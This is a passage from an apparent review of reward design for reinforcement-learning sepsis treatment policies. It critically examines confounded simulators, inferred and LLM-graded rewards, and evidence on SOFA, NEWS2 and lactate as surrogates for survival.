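A simulator can show whether an algorithm finds the policy that its reward favours, and how the reward's weights affect survival among simulated patients. It can't make up for information missing from the records it was built from. Suppose 100 patients have identical charts, but 40 look ashen and 60 look well. Doctors give norepinephrine only to the 40 who look ashen. Of these, 40% die, but 50% would have died without the drug. Of the other 60, 10% die. In total, 22 of the 100 patients die.

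Because the records omit the patients' ashen skin, a simulator built from them predicts that 40% of such patients die with norepinephrine and 10% without it. Withholding the drug from everyone therefore cuts deaths from 22 to 10 per 100 patients in the simulator, but would raise them to 26 in reality. Simulating more patients makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. A reward based purely on survival doesn't help either, because the simulator is wrong about which patients survive.

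Researchers still train policies in simulators of this kind. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes one built from 20,092 stays in MIMIC-IV. A treatment system based on a language model trains in this simulator and also queries it when choosing doses. Any confounding in those records can therefore affect the system both during training and in use.

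Researchers usually check such a simulator by comparing its predictions with real patients whose data they set aside. The simulator in the example above would pass because it correctly predicts what happens to the patients doctors treated and to those they did not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *MedGym* and note that records from a second hospital would not remove it, because they too show only what happened under the treatment each patient received.

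## Rewards learned from clinicians' decisions and notes

Researchers wrote the rewards in those experiments by hand, and they have never agreed on the weights. *medR* (2026), a paper on using language models to design clinical rewards, calls handwritten formulas brittle. Some researchers have instead tried to infer the reward from the treatments clinicians chose or the notes they wrote afterwards. An inferred reward is no easier to test offline, but it may reflect medical judgement more closely.

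### Inferring goals from treatment decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain recorded decisions, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy. Riachi and colleagues point out that the inverse method assumes the decisions are optimal for some hidden reward. If doctors start norepinephrine whenever mean arterial pressure drops below 65 mm Hg and reduce it as soon as they can, the algorithm might infer a large reward for pressures above 65 and a small penalty for using the drug.

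*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) applied this approach to vasopressors in sepsis, because clinicians find it hard to list everything they take into account. One aim was to find out whether the goals suggested by clinicians' decisions match the goals they state. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) similarly looks for the intermediate goals behind experts' decisions. Neither aim depends much on whether the decisions were right.

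The assumption that doctors provide near-optimal care matters a great deal if the inferred reward is then used to improve treatment. If doctors already treat patients optimally, the best policy under that reward is to do what they do, but otherwise the reward can encode their mistakes. Suppose doctors at one hospital habitually start norepinephrine two hours late. A large penalty for using norepinephrine would explain the delay, and a policy trained with that penalty would start the drug late too. Tan and colleagues reject the assumption for similar reasons, citing differences in expertise, hospital protocols and patients.

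Many different rewards can also explain the same decisions. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, including the doctors'. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2019 study of ventilator weaning and sedation whose reward had terms for vital signs, being on the ventilator and being off it, with seven parameters setting the balance between them. A policy trained with the inferred parameters matched doctors' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time, and a baseline policy matched them 99.7% of the time, so agreement with doctors was no reason to prefer the inferred reward.

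*Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* infers only safety limits from doctors' behaviour and keeps a handwritten reward based on SOFA.

### Seven inferred rewards for sepsis

*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combined inverse reinforcement learning with a search for measurements that predict death. The study used 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 14.5% died, and divided each stay into one-hour steps. A component called a mini-tree identified the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and the prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot, as the two most important measurements for predicting death.

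They then built rewards from changes in three pairs of variables: SOFA and quick SOFA (a short bedside version), mean arterial pressure and lactate, and the two measurements from the mini-tree. They used inverse reinforcement learning to set the weight of each change. Using each pair alone and in every combination gave seven rewards.

| Changes counted in the reward | Expected return | Estimated mortality |
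|---|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA | −0.028 | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | −0.180 | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting | −0.025 | 14.7% |
| SOFA pair, blood pressure and lactate | 0.029 | 14.1% |
| SOFA pair, oxygen and clotting | 0.037 | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting | 0.231 | 11.3% |
| All six | 0.155 | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' treatment | −0.029 | 14.5% |

The best variant's estimated mortality is 3.2 percentage points below the clinicians', which is far more believable than the near-elimination of deaths reported in some earlier studies. But the variant combines two pairs that, used separately, did no better than the clinicians, and one of them did clearly worse.

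None of the seven rewards includes death, so the mortality figures are converted from estimated returns. Yu and Huang estimated the value of each recorded decision, sorted the decisions into bands by value, and calculated the share of patients in each band who died. They then estimated each new policy's return with a doubly robust method and used the mortality at that return as the policy's mortality. This conversion has the same weakness as Wu and colleagues' survival figures.

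The eight results lie close to a single curve, which suggests that Yu and Huang converted returns to mortality in the same way for all seven rewards, even though each return is in the units of its own reward. Doubling every weight in a reward would double a policy's return without changing any treatment, and a positive return would then convert to a lower mortality. Some of the difference between 11.3% and 14.5% may therefore come from the size of the weights.

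Yu and Huang's description of clinicians' treatment also looks odd. They report that clinicians most often chose a high dose of both fluid and vasopressor, but Lu and colleagues found no vasopressor in 84% of one-hour windows in the same database. The learned policies recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave, but that comparison depends on an accurate record of the clinicians' doses.

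### A reward from simulated debate

Sukovic and Radanovic wanted policies whose decisions a doctor could check against evidence. They first trained a baseline policy on the SOFA-lactate reward. Whenever a second policy chose a treatment, two further algorithms debated it against the baseline's choice. They took turns to reveal one of the patient's 44 measurements until each had revealed three. A neural network acting as the judge saw only those six numbers and scored the two treatments. The second policy gained 5 points if its treatment scored higher and lost 5 if it scored lower. Its full reward at each step was

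r = (1 − λ) · (SOFA-lactate reward) + λ · (debate reward)

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.5, survival is worth 15 points more than death, and winning a debate is worth 5 points more than losing one. Ignoring discounting, winning three debates instead of losing them therefore counts as much as the patient's life.

Sukovic and Radanovic trained the judge on artificial comparisons between the treatment a clinician gave and a random alternative, always labelling the clinician's treatment as better. No doctor judged any of the debates. The debate reward therefore mostly rewards treatments that resemble doctors' choices, and using it assumes that those choices were good. With six randomly chosen measurements, the judge picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. This rose to nearly 90% when a trained debater chose measurements to support the clinician's treatment.

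An opponent arguing for the other treatment could lower the figure to 38% if the first debater had trained alone, but only to about 85% if it had trained against an adversary. Debate training therefore makes the evidence harder to rebut, but it can't show that the treatment helps the patient, because the judge's criteria for a good treatment didn't depend on patient outcomes.

### Grading discharge summaries

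The reward that Tan and colleagues published in April 2026 depends on how each stay turned out. A discharge summary is the account a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital or dies. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and graded the stay from 1 to 5:

- 1: sudden or early death that better care might have prevented
- 2: death after a long or unavoidable decline
- 3: survival with severe lasting harm, such as new permanent dialysis, or discharge to a hospice
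- 4: reasonable recovery with significant continuing illness
- 5: good recovery

The scale addresses some of the objections to rewarding survival alone. Dying patients who move to a hospice and patients who leave on new dialysis no longer count as full successes. The two lowest grades are harder to defend. For a death, the instructions favour a 2 if the patient arrived with metastatic cancer or several failing organs, and a 1 if the death seemed out of proportion to the illness. A frail patient's death can therefore rank above a previously healthy patient's, even if both had the same treatment.

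Tan and colleagues used 25,370 stays from MIMIC-IV, 3,877 of which (15.3%) ended in death. They excluded stays shorter than 12 hours or longer than 21 days, which removed the fastest deaths and the longest periods of organ support.

To check the model's grades, three clinicians graded 150 of the summaries. Agreement was measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The average kappa was 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. The model gave the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time and was within one grade 99% of the time.

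The model therefore grades these summaries about as consistently as doctors do. Part of the task is easy, since a summary makes clear whether the patient died, and every death gets a 1 or a 2. The clinicians read the same text as the model, so their agreement doesn't show whether a summary is a good guide to the quality of treatment. In the paper's example, a patient with low blood pressure needed norepinephrine briefly, had two coronary stents inserted and went home. The model gave a 4, citing the quick end of norepinephrine and the stents. That grade helps to set the reward for doses of fluid and vasopressor, although the stents may have helped the patient more.

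### From grades to a reward

The grade describes a whole hospital stay, but a policy needs a reward for each four-hour window. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network to produce a reward r(s, a) from the patient's 48 measurements and the treatment in that window. The rewards in a record add up to a total, R. For two patients i and j, a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for turning comparisons into scores, gives the probability that i had the better stay:

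P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / [exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)]

The probability is 73% if the totals are 2 and 1, and 50% if they are equal. Training adjusts the network so that patients with higher grades get higher totals, with a wider margin when the grades are further apart.

The language model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it covers sepsis management. Each pair's weight is the difference in grades multiplied by both relevance scores. A pair with grades 5 and 2 and relevance 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16. With grades 5 and 4 and relevance 0.5 for both, the weight is only 0.25. Agreement was lower on relevance than on grades, both among clinicians (kappa 0.684 for relevance) and between the model and clinicians (0.661). This seems to matter little, since leaving relevance out hardly changed the results in Amsterdam.

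The comparison uses only totals, so the grades give little information about which time window affected the outcome. A patient may get excellent care for three days, then catch pneumonia two weeks later and die. The low grade then counts against the early treatment, because the training record stops 48 hours after the onset of sepsis and omits the pneumonia.

A more serious problem is that the reward depends directly on treatment, so confounding by indication can distort the definition of a good result. If doctors give norepinephrine to patients who look ashen, and those patients end up with low grades, the fitted reward for norepinephrine falls, even if the drug saved some of them. Confounding also distorts estimates of a drug's effect under the SOFA-lactate formula, but that formula still defines a good result the same way for every patient.

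Tan and colleagues plotted the fitted reward for different doses. In patients with a SOFA score below 5, higher doses consistently lowered the reward. In patients with a score above 15, the reward was higher for moderate treatment than for minimal treatment, so it does not penalise drugs in everyone. The pattern makes clinical sense, but confounding would also produce the result in mild cases.

### Four rewards compared by correlation

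Tan and colleagues compared their reward with three others by adding up each reward over a patient's record and correlating the totals with patient outcomes. They used Spearman correlation, which compares patients' rank order on two measures and ranges from −1 to 1. The outcomes included death in hospital and organ support-free days in the first week, meaning days alive without vasopressors, mechanical ventilation or dialysis.

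They repeated the test on about 4,400 patients in AmsterdamUMCdb, 22% of whom died. That database lacks a few of the variables, so they refitted the reward in MIMIC-IV without those variables and applied it unchanged to the Dutch patients.

| Reward | Death, MIMIC-IV | Support-free days, MIMIC-IV | Death, Amsterdam | Support-free days, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.76 | 0.68 |
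| SOFA-lactate | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.72 | 0.67 |
| Discharge summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.69 | 0.74 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.56 | 0.60 |

The reward learned from discharge summaries correlates most closely with organ support-free days in both databases, but two of the other rewards correlate slightly more closely with death. When the researchers shuffled the grades among patients before fitting, the correlations in the Amsterdam database dropped to about zero, so the grades do carry information.

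The reward for survival has a correlation of only −0.64 with death. The correlation would be −1 if every survivor had a total of +R and every patient who died had −R, so survivors' totals must differ from one another. The most likely reason is discounting, which would give survivors with short records higher totals than survivors with long ones, although Tan and colleagues do not state whether they discounted the sums.

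Every survivor still ranks above every patient who died, but the correlation falls because a yes-or-no outcome can't match the differences within each group. If no two patients have the same total and a share p of them die, the strongest possible correlation is

√(3 × p × (1 − p))

The maximum for the death figures is 0.62 at 15.3% mortality and 0.72 at Amsterdam's 22%, though ties, for example among survivors with full-length records, raise it a little. The reported 0.64 and 0.76 are therefore about as strong as they could be.

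On that scale, the −0.57 for the discharge-summary reward means that, about 96% of the time, a randomly chosen survivor has a higher total than a randomly chosen patient who died. In Amsterdam the figure is about 98%. The comparable figure for SOFA-2 is 79% for deaths in intensive care. The new reward uses up to three days of measurements, which should help, but 98% would still be remarkable in a hospital whose outcomes were not used to fit it. One possible explanation is that the totals also include a reward for the final outcome, though the published formula has no such term.

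At least part of the advantage on organ support-free days, which are days without a vasopressor or ventilator, has a simpler explanation. The network's inputs include the vasopressor dose and whether the patient is on a ventilator. A reward that falls when a patient is on a vasopressor will track this outcome fairly well, regardless of what it captures about recovery. Randomised trials are needed to determine whether treatments that improve such measures also save lives.

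All these correlations compare different patients. A reward equal to minus the SOFA score on arrival would also correlate with both outcomes, even though no treatment could change it. To guide a policy, a reward has to rank two treatments correctly for the same patient, which a correlation across patients of different severity doesn't test.

Discharge summaries add some hindsight to the grades, because the doctor writing one knows whether the patient lived. The doctor may describe the same two litres of fluid as prompt resuscitation if the patient survived, or as an early sign of refractory shock if the patient died. The language model grades how well treatment worked from that summary, not from an independent record of the decisions.

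### Distance from each policy

Tan and colleagues also trained a policy on each reward, using the same algorithm and settings. They did not compare the policies with off-policy evaluation, because it estimates return under one fixed reward and each policy had trained on a different one. This is a good reason not to compare each policy's return under its own reward, but they could have scored all the policies on one outcome, as Sukovic and Radanovic did with +1 for discharge and −1 for death. Avoiding such estimates was still reasonable, given how unstable they were in Luo's comparison.

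Instead, Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's recorded care was from each policy. Fluid and vasopressor doses both have levels from 0 to 4. If the policy recommends level 1 for fluid and 0 for vasopressor, and the doctor gives level 4 of both, the distance for that window is √(3² + 4²) = 5. They averaged the distance over the stay and used regression to relate it to outcomes:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × (average distance) + (adjustment for the patient's initial condition)

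The analysis used logistic regression for death and adjusted for age, other illnesses, SOFA, lactate, ventilation and shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure). β₁ favours a policy if patients do worse the further their care is from it. The table gives the change per standard deviation of extra distance in MIMIC-IV.

| Policy trained on | Odds of death | Support-free days | Hours to recover from shock | Fluid per window (mL) |
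|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 | +61 |
| SOFA-lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 | +17 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 | +18 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 | +32 |
| None (random treatment) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 | +15 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that their policy does about as well as the survival policy on mortality, and better on recovery with less treatment. They describe these findings as associations, not effects. The policies ranked in much the same order on support-free days in Amsterdam, with theirs again first.

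However, patients further from the new policy get more fluid almost by definition. The policy recommends minimal treatment for milder cases, so a patient's distance from it is often close to the dose the patient received. A policy that never gave either drug would probably appear to reduce treatment even more on this test.

Differences in illness can produce a similar pattern in the other columns, as in the AI Clinician's comparison of doses. Adjusting for the patient's condition at the start removes some of this effect, but doesn't account for later changes. If shock worsens on the second day, the doctor raises the vasopressor dose, which moves treatment further from a policy that recommends low doses, and the patient is also more likely to die. The regression result then favors the policy, even though the worsening shock led to both the higher dose and the higher risk of death.

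The random policy was meant to show that the method doesn't favour just any policy, but distance from it was still associated with outcomes. In MIMIC-IV, patients whose treatment was further from random had more support-free days and recovered from shock sooner. This is probably because a random level from 0 to 4 is on average 2 levels away from no treatment but only 1.2 away from the middle level, so untreated patients, usually the mildest cases, are far from random treatment. Patients on the highest doses are also far from it, which may be why greater distance was associated with 27% higher odds of death in Amsterdam.

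In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues had run a more revealing control, plotting mortality against the gap between recommended and recorded doses for a learned policy, a random policy and a policy that never treated anyone. Mortality was lowest near a gap of zero in all three plots, and for vasopressors the plots were indistinguishable. This was partly because most dose ranges were tiny compared with the largest doses, a problem Tan avoids by using dose levels. It was also due to confounding by indication, which using levels doesn't remove. Running the no-treatment policy through Tan's regression would give some idea of how much of the 0.84-day difference comes from dose alone.

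## Whether SOFA and NEWS2 can stand in for survival

Clinical trialists had to rank treatments by something quicker to measure than survival long before anyone designed rewards for learned treatment policies. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as one that researchers measure instead of a patient's survival, symptoms or ability to function. Researchers use one because they expect it to predict a treatment's effect on the outcome that matters. Trials that rely on surrogates can be smaller and shorter, which also means they may miss harms.

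### Two different claims

A reward built on SOFA is a sound stand-in for survival only if treatments that lower the score also reduce deaths. This may not be true even if patients with higher scores die more often.

Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group. In the control group, 50 patients have a low SOFA score on the third day and 5 of them die, while 50 have a high score and 20 of them die. The new drug moves 20 patients from a high score to a low one without changing their illness, perhaps because it replaces a drug that counts towards SOFA with one that doesn't. Eight of those 20 die, as they would have without the new drug. The treated group then has 70 patients with low scores, of whom 13 die, and 30 with high scores, of whom 12 die. In both groups, patients with high scores are more than twice as likely to die as those with low scores. The drug lowers the average score, but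 25 patients die in each group. If it also caused two more deaths from clots, 27 treated patients would die, and their average score would still be lower than the control group's.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set formal conditions for a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reviews. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment that affects the surrogate must also affect the outcome. The surrogate must also capture the whole effect of the treatment, so that among patients with the same score, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they had. The made-up drug fails this last condition because, among patients with low scores, 10% die in the control group and 19% in the treated group.

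Meeting the conditions doesn't prove that a treatment works through the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the surrogate and the outcome can share causes, which the conditions don't account for. Two patients with the same SOFA score may differ in how ill they are, so comparing them is not the same as holding the score fixed in an experiment. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the treatment improves the surrogate and patients with a better surrogate do better, but the treatment still does harm.

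A more direct check is to compare treatments' effects on the surrogate with their effects on the outcome across many randomised trials. If the surrogate is good, trials with a large effect on one will have a large effect on the other. The strength of this relationship, usually given as R² (the share of variation explained), is called trial-level surrogacy. According to guidance for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for Britain's health service, an association among individual patients is not enough (cited in Weir and Taylor). The correlations that Tan and colleagues reported for their four rewards are all among individual patients.

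### How well the scores predict death

The first claim has plenty of evidence. Most studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. A score that predicts no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

The figures below come from four studies. *Comparative prognostic accuracy of sepsis scores for hospital mortality in adults* (Kovach, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) covers 10,942 patients with suspected infection in Seattle and uses NEWS, the first version of the early warning score. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) covers 29,820 admissions in Stockholm. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* (Pei, Gu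 and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 1,089 patients from a Chinese sepsis trial. *Application of a 72 h National Early Warning Score* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) covers 699 patients in Taiwan.

| Patients | Death counted | SOFA | SOFA-2 | NEWS or NEWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, suspected infection, outside intensive care | in hospital | 0.86 | – | 0.84 |
| Seattle, suspected infection, in intensive care | in hospital | 0.82 | – | 0.70 |
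| Stockholm, all intensive care, day 1 | 30 days | 0.80 | 0.81 | – |
| Stockholm, sepsis, day 1 | 30 days | similar to SOFA-2 | 0.72 | – |
| Stockholm, SOFA of 10 or more on admission | 30 days | 0.64 | 0.62 | – |
| China, sepsis | 28 days | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Taiwan, sepsis in intensive care, day 3 | 28 days | 0.68 | – | 0.67 |

SOFA predicts death fairly well in intensive care patients overall but noticeably worse in those with sepsis, for whom researchers have mostly used it as a reward. Everyone with sepsis has some organ failure by definition, so their scores vary less. Age and chronic illness also affect survival without necessarily changing the score. In MIMIC-IV, *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* found an AUROC of 0.85 in patients aged 18 to 44 but 0.72 in those aged 75 and over. Among the Stockholm patients who arrived with a SOFA of 10 or more,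 45% died, and the score distinguished them from the survivors little better than chance.

How well a score predicts death also depends heavily on which patients a study includes. In the Chinese trial, where 9% of patients died in intensive care, SOFA-2 predicted those deaths with an AUROC of 0.65. In *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis*, a study of 222 patients at one centre, 58% died in intensive care and the AUROC was 0.85. The Chinese trial excluded patients expected to die soon, whose deaths are some of the easiest to predict.

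Much less evidence supports NEWS2 in intensive care. In Seattle, the older NEWS was the best of four scores at predicting which ward patients would move to intensive care (0.94), a task close to its intended use. Once patients were in intensive care, it predicted death clearly less well than SOFA. Hsu's group found that NEWS2 on admission could not predict death within a week. After 72 hours it did about as well as SOFA, but the study had excluded patients who died in the first three days, the period most sepsis policies cover.

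In *Investigating the Predictive Power of the National Early Warning Score*, Yousefifard, Heydarzadeh Jazi and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from 300 intensive care patients in Tehran, all aged 60 or under. The AUROC of NEWS for death rose from 0.70 on admission to 0.87 at 24 hours. They conclude that NEWS at 24 hours outperforms SOFA, but they recorded SOFA only on admission. At that point, the two scores predicted death or heart failure almost equally well (AUROC 0.70 for NEWS and 0.71 for SOFA).

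Luo and colleagues chose NEWS2 for their reward partly because some clinical studies suggest it does better than SOFA in sepsis. These figures don't support this for intensive care patients, and even outside intensive care NEWS predicts death only weakly. According to *A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS*, a meta-analysis of patients with suspected sepsis, a positive NEWS raises an estimated 20% risk of death to only 28%.

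### Change in SOFA, between patients and between trials

Several rewards use the change in a score instead of its level, but change is worse at predicting which patients die. In Stockholm, Helleberg's group measured change in SOFA both from the first day and from the day before, and the AUROC was below 0.6 on every day with either method. *Automated Calculation of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, an earlier paper from the same group, also found that the level predicted death better than the change on every day in intensive care. *The early change of SOFA score as a prognostic marker* is more positive about change, and proposes an early fall of 25% as a marker of survival at 28 days.

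It makes sense that the score's level predicts better than its change, because a patient whose score falls from 14 to 10 has improved but is still much sicker than one who has been at 4 throughout. In a randomised trial this advantage should disappear, since both groups start with roughly the same scores.

De Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017) provide the main evidence on the second claim in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*. They collected 87 trials, published up to May 2016, that reported both SOFA and deaths. About 40% of the trials were in severe sepsis or septic shock. For each trial, they calculated the difference in SOFA between the two groups, in standard deviations, and the odds ratio for death. They fitted a line through these pairs, giving more weight to trials that measured mortality more precisely. A slope of zero would mean effects on SOFA are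 unrelated to effects on mortality.

| SOFA measure in the trial | Trials | Slope (95% interval where given) | Mortality effect explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 87 | 0.49 (0.17 to 0.82) | 9% |
| Score on a fixed day | 58 | 0.35 (−0.04 to 0.75) | 3% |
| Change from baseline, all types | 25 | 0.70 (0.26 to 1.14) | 32% |
| Change from baseline to a fixed day | 18 | 0.74 | 35% |
| Change from baseline to the highest score | 7 | 0.54 (not significant) | 9% |
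| Highest score | 9 | 1.03 (not significant) | 36% |

Among individual patients, the score on a given day separates survivors from other patients best, but across trials it had almost no relationship with treatment effects on mortality. In many trials, the treated group had a better score on the chosen day but more deaths, or a worse score but fewer deaths. Adjusting for differences in starting scores, which can arise by chance between small groups, did not strengthen the relationship. Change from baseline tracked effects on mortality better, and de Grooth and colleagues recommend it for future trials.

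This is mildly encouraging for anyone choosing a reward, because the SOFA part of Raghu's formula adds up to roughly the first score minus the last. But even for change in SOFA, the better measure, an R² of 32% leaves about two thirds of the variation in the mortality effect unexplained. The contrast between 3% and 32% may also overstate how much better that measure is, because the intervals around the two slopes overlap a good deal and most of the trials behind them are different.

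The slope gives a rough estimate of how much lower mortality might be for each point of improvement in SOFA. De Grooth and colleagues equate a one-point difference in SOFA change with a twofold difference in the odds of death. That seems to confuse units, because their slope is per standard deviation and the average standard deviation was 2.64 points. Per point, the odds ratio is e^(0.70/2.64), or about 1.3. At the trials' median mortality of 28%, an average improvement of one point would therefore correspond to a mortality of about 23%. The ends of the interval give a reduction of between 2 and 8 percentage points.

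A SOFA point is worth 0.4 percentage points of survival in Raghu's reward, 2.0 in Wang's and 6.7 in Liu's. Only Wang's and Liu's values fall within the range of the trial figure. Treating the trial figure as the correct weight would be a mistake, because it averages over very different treatments. A reward that already includes survival would also count some of the same benefit twice if it used that weight.

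Trialists like SOFA because it lets them run smaller trials. De Grooth and colleagues estimate that 110 patients per group are enough to detect a one-point difference between groups in how much SOFA changes. Detecting a fall in mortality from 28% to 23% with the same statistical power takes about 1,200 per group.

The meta-regression has other weaknesses. The median trial had 64 patients, and only 18 of the 87 had more than 200. The trials counted deaths at different times, and de Grooth and colleagues had summary figures for each trial but not individual patients' data. They also note that publication bias could have distorted the relationship. But results were similar in the sepsis trials, the larger trials and the better-designed ones.

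A relationship averaged over many treatments may also fail for a treatment that the score counts. ATHOS-3, a trial of the vasopressor angiotensin II, reported a significant improvement in the circulation part of SOFA. *The SOFA score* notes that the researchers left angiotensin II out when adding up each patient's vasopressor dose. If it replaced some norepinephrine, the score would fall even if the patient needed just as much support. A policy rewarded for lowering the original SOFA score would gain in the same way by replacing norepinephrine with vasopressin. Most of the 87 trials tested other treatments, including nutrition, devices and ventilation, so their average slope is a poor guide to policies that set vasopressor doses.

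### What happens to the score when a patient dies or leaves

Patients stop having SOFA scores when they die or leave intensive care, so changes in the average score can be misleading. Suppose five patients have a score of 14 and five have a score of 6, for an average of 10. If three of the sicker patients die and nobody else's score changes, the average falls to 8.3, which looks like an improvement. If the five healthier patients move to a ward instead, the average rises to 14, so a treatment that gets people out of intensive care sooner can look harmful.

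Trialists can fill in the missing scores in several ways, which can produce different averages. If they carry each dead patient's last score forward, the average in the first case stays at 10, so the three deaths have no effect on it. If they give each dead patient the maximum score of 24, the average rises to 13. De Grooth and colleagues accept either method, and allow a score of 0 for discharged patients, provided that researchers report what they did, which only a minority of the trials had done.

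Molinnus, Beulertz and colleagues (2024), in *Observational study of missing SOFA score data frequency in RCTs*, re-examined the same 87 trials to see how often scores were missing. Only one trial explicitly reported complete scores for the first four days. Even after allowing for the methods used to fill gaps, 34% of trials with an early measurement clearly had missing scores. After day 10 the figure was 64%, and many other trials gave too little information to tell. Only nine trials explained how they handled deaths. Three used a fixed value, three carried the last score forward, and three excluded the patients who died.

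This makes the 32% harder to interpret. In a trial that gives dead patients a score of 24, more deaths mean a worse average SOFA, so the scoring rule itself creates part of the link between SOFA and mortality. Trials that leave dead patients out weaken the link, because deaths among the sickest patients improve the average. Molinnus's group did not re-estimate the relationship under a single rule, so it is unclear which distortion is larger.

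Another option is to average each patient's daily scores up to death. The protocol of *Remote ischemic conditioning in septic shock (RECO-Sepsis)* does this over the first days of the trial, so that every patient contributes a score and none has to be assigned after death. The average also predicts death well among individual patients, with an AUROC of 0.83 for SOFA-2 in Stockholm. But it can count a death as a better result than a recovery. A patient who dies on the first day with a score of 12 has an average of 12, while one who scores 14, 14, 12, 12 and 10 and recovers has an average of 12.4. Rewards that penalise the level of a score at every step have much the same fault, because the penalties stop when the patient dies. Only three of the trials that de Grooth and colleagues found used an average score, too few to analyse.

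### Lactate

Lactate contributes most of the intermediate reward in Raghu's formula, and nearly all the evidence for it as a stand-in for survival concerns individual patients. *Review of the Predictive Value of Biomarkers in Sepsis Mortality* describes a study by Ryoo and colleagues of 1,060 patients with septic shock, a quarter of whom died within 28 days. Six hours into treatment, median lactate was 2.5 mmol/L in survivors and 4.6 mmol/L in those who died. Lactate clearance, the percentage by which lactate had fallen, was 35% in survivors and 15% in those who died.

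After adjustment for other differences, lactate level and lactate clearance were both still associated with death, but the level predicted it better. Each extra percentage point of clearance was associated with an odds ratio for death of 0.992, so the 20-point gap corresponds to about 15% lower odds. As with SOFA, the reward uses the change even though the level is the better predictor.

A treatment can also alter lactate without improving oxygen supply to the tissues. Doctors used to take high lactate as a sign that tissues were short of oxygen, but the review lists accelerated sugar metabolism under adrenergic stress (from adrenaline-like hormones) as one of the main causes of high lactate in sepsis, along with slow removal of lactate from the blood and drug side effects. *Failure of Lactate Clearance Predicts the Outcome of Critically Ill Septic Patients* adds that adrenaline-like drugs,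 such as norepinephrine, can also affect lactate. A policy might therefore lower lactate partly by using less norepinephrine, even if the patient's circulation had not improved.

Lactate and NEWS2 seem to have no equivalent of the SOFA meta-regression. In Raghu's formula, a 1 mmol/L fall in lactate counts as much as a gain of 5 percentage points in survival. Without trial data, it is hard to say whether that weight is too high by a factor of two or twenty.

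### Ranking outcomes in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2

Many trialists now combine death with other outcomes instead of replacing it. The largest recent example in septic shock is ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, which Glenn Hernandez and colleagues published in 2025. *Capillary Refill-Guided Resuscitation Improves Outcomes in Early Septic Shock* (Baranwal, 2026) summarises it. The trial randomised 1,501 patients in 86 intensive care units within four hours of the onset of shock. In one group, doctors adjusted fluids and vasopressors to normalise capillary refill time, which is how long colour takes to return to the skin after it is pressed. The other group had usual care.

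The main outcome combined death, duration of organ support (vasopressors, ventilation and dialysis) and time in hospital, all measured at 28 days. The researchers compared pairs of patients, one from each group. If only one of them died, the survivor won. If death did not settle the comparison, the patient with less time on organ support won, and if that was also equal, the one with the shorter hospital stay won. The capillary refill group won nearly 49% of comparisons and lost just over 42%, a statistically significant win ratio of 1.16.

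Most of the advantage came from shorter organ support, and the difference in mortality was modest. For example, if a quarter of patients die in each group, then in 37.5% of pairs one patient dies and the other lives, and these pairs split evenly between the groups. In another 56% both survive, so the comparison depends on organ support or time in hospital.

The ranking improves on a weighted sum in one respect, which is that no reduction in days on a ventilator can make a death beat a survival within a pair. Across a whole trial, though, a treatment can win even if it leads to more deaths. Suppose 27% of patients die with the new treatment and 25% with the old one, and that among pairs in which both patients survive, the new treatment wins 56% and loses the rest. If pairs in which both die count as ties, the new treatment wins 48.9% of all comparisons and loses 44.3%, for a win ratio of 1.10.

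Doctors in ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 knew which group each patient was in, and they decided when to stop vasopressors and ventilation. The protocol guided vasopressor treatment, so part of the difference in organ support may come from following different rules. Patients may still have benefited, but the win ratio can't distinguish a faster recovery from an earlier decision to stop a drug.

### Organ support-free days

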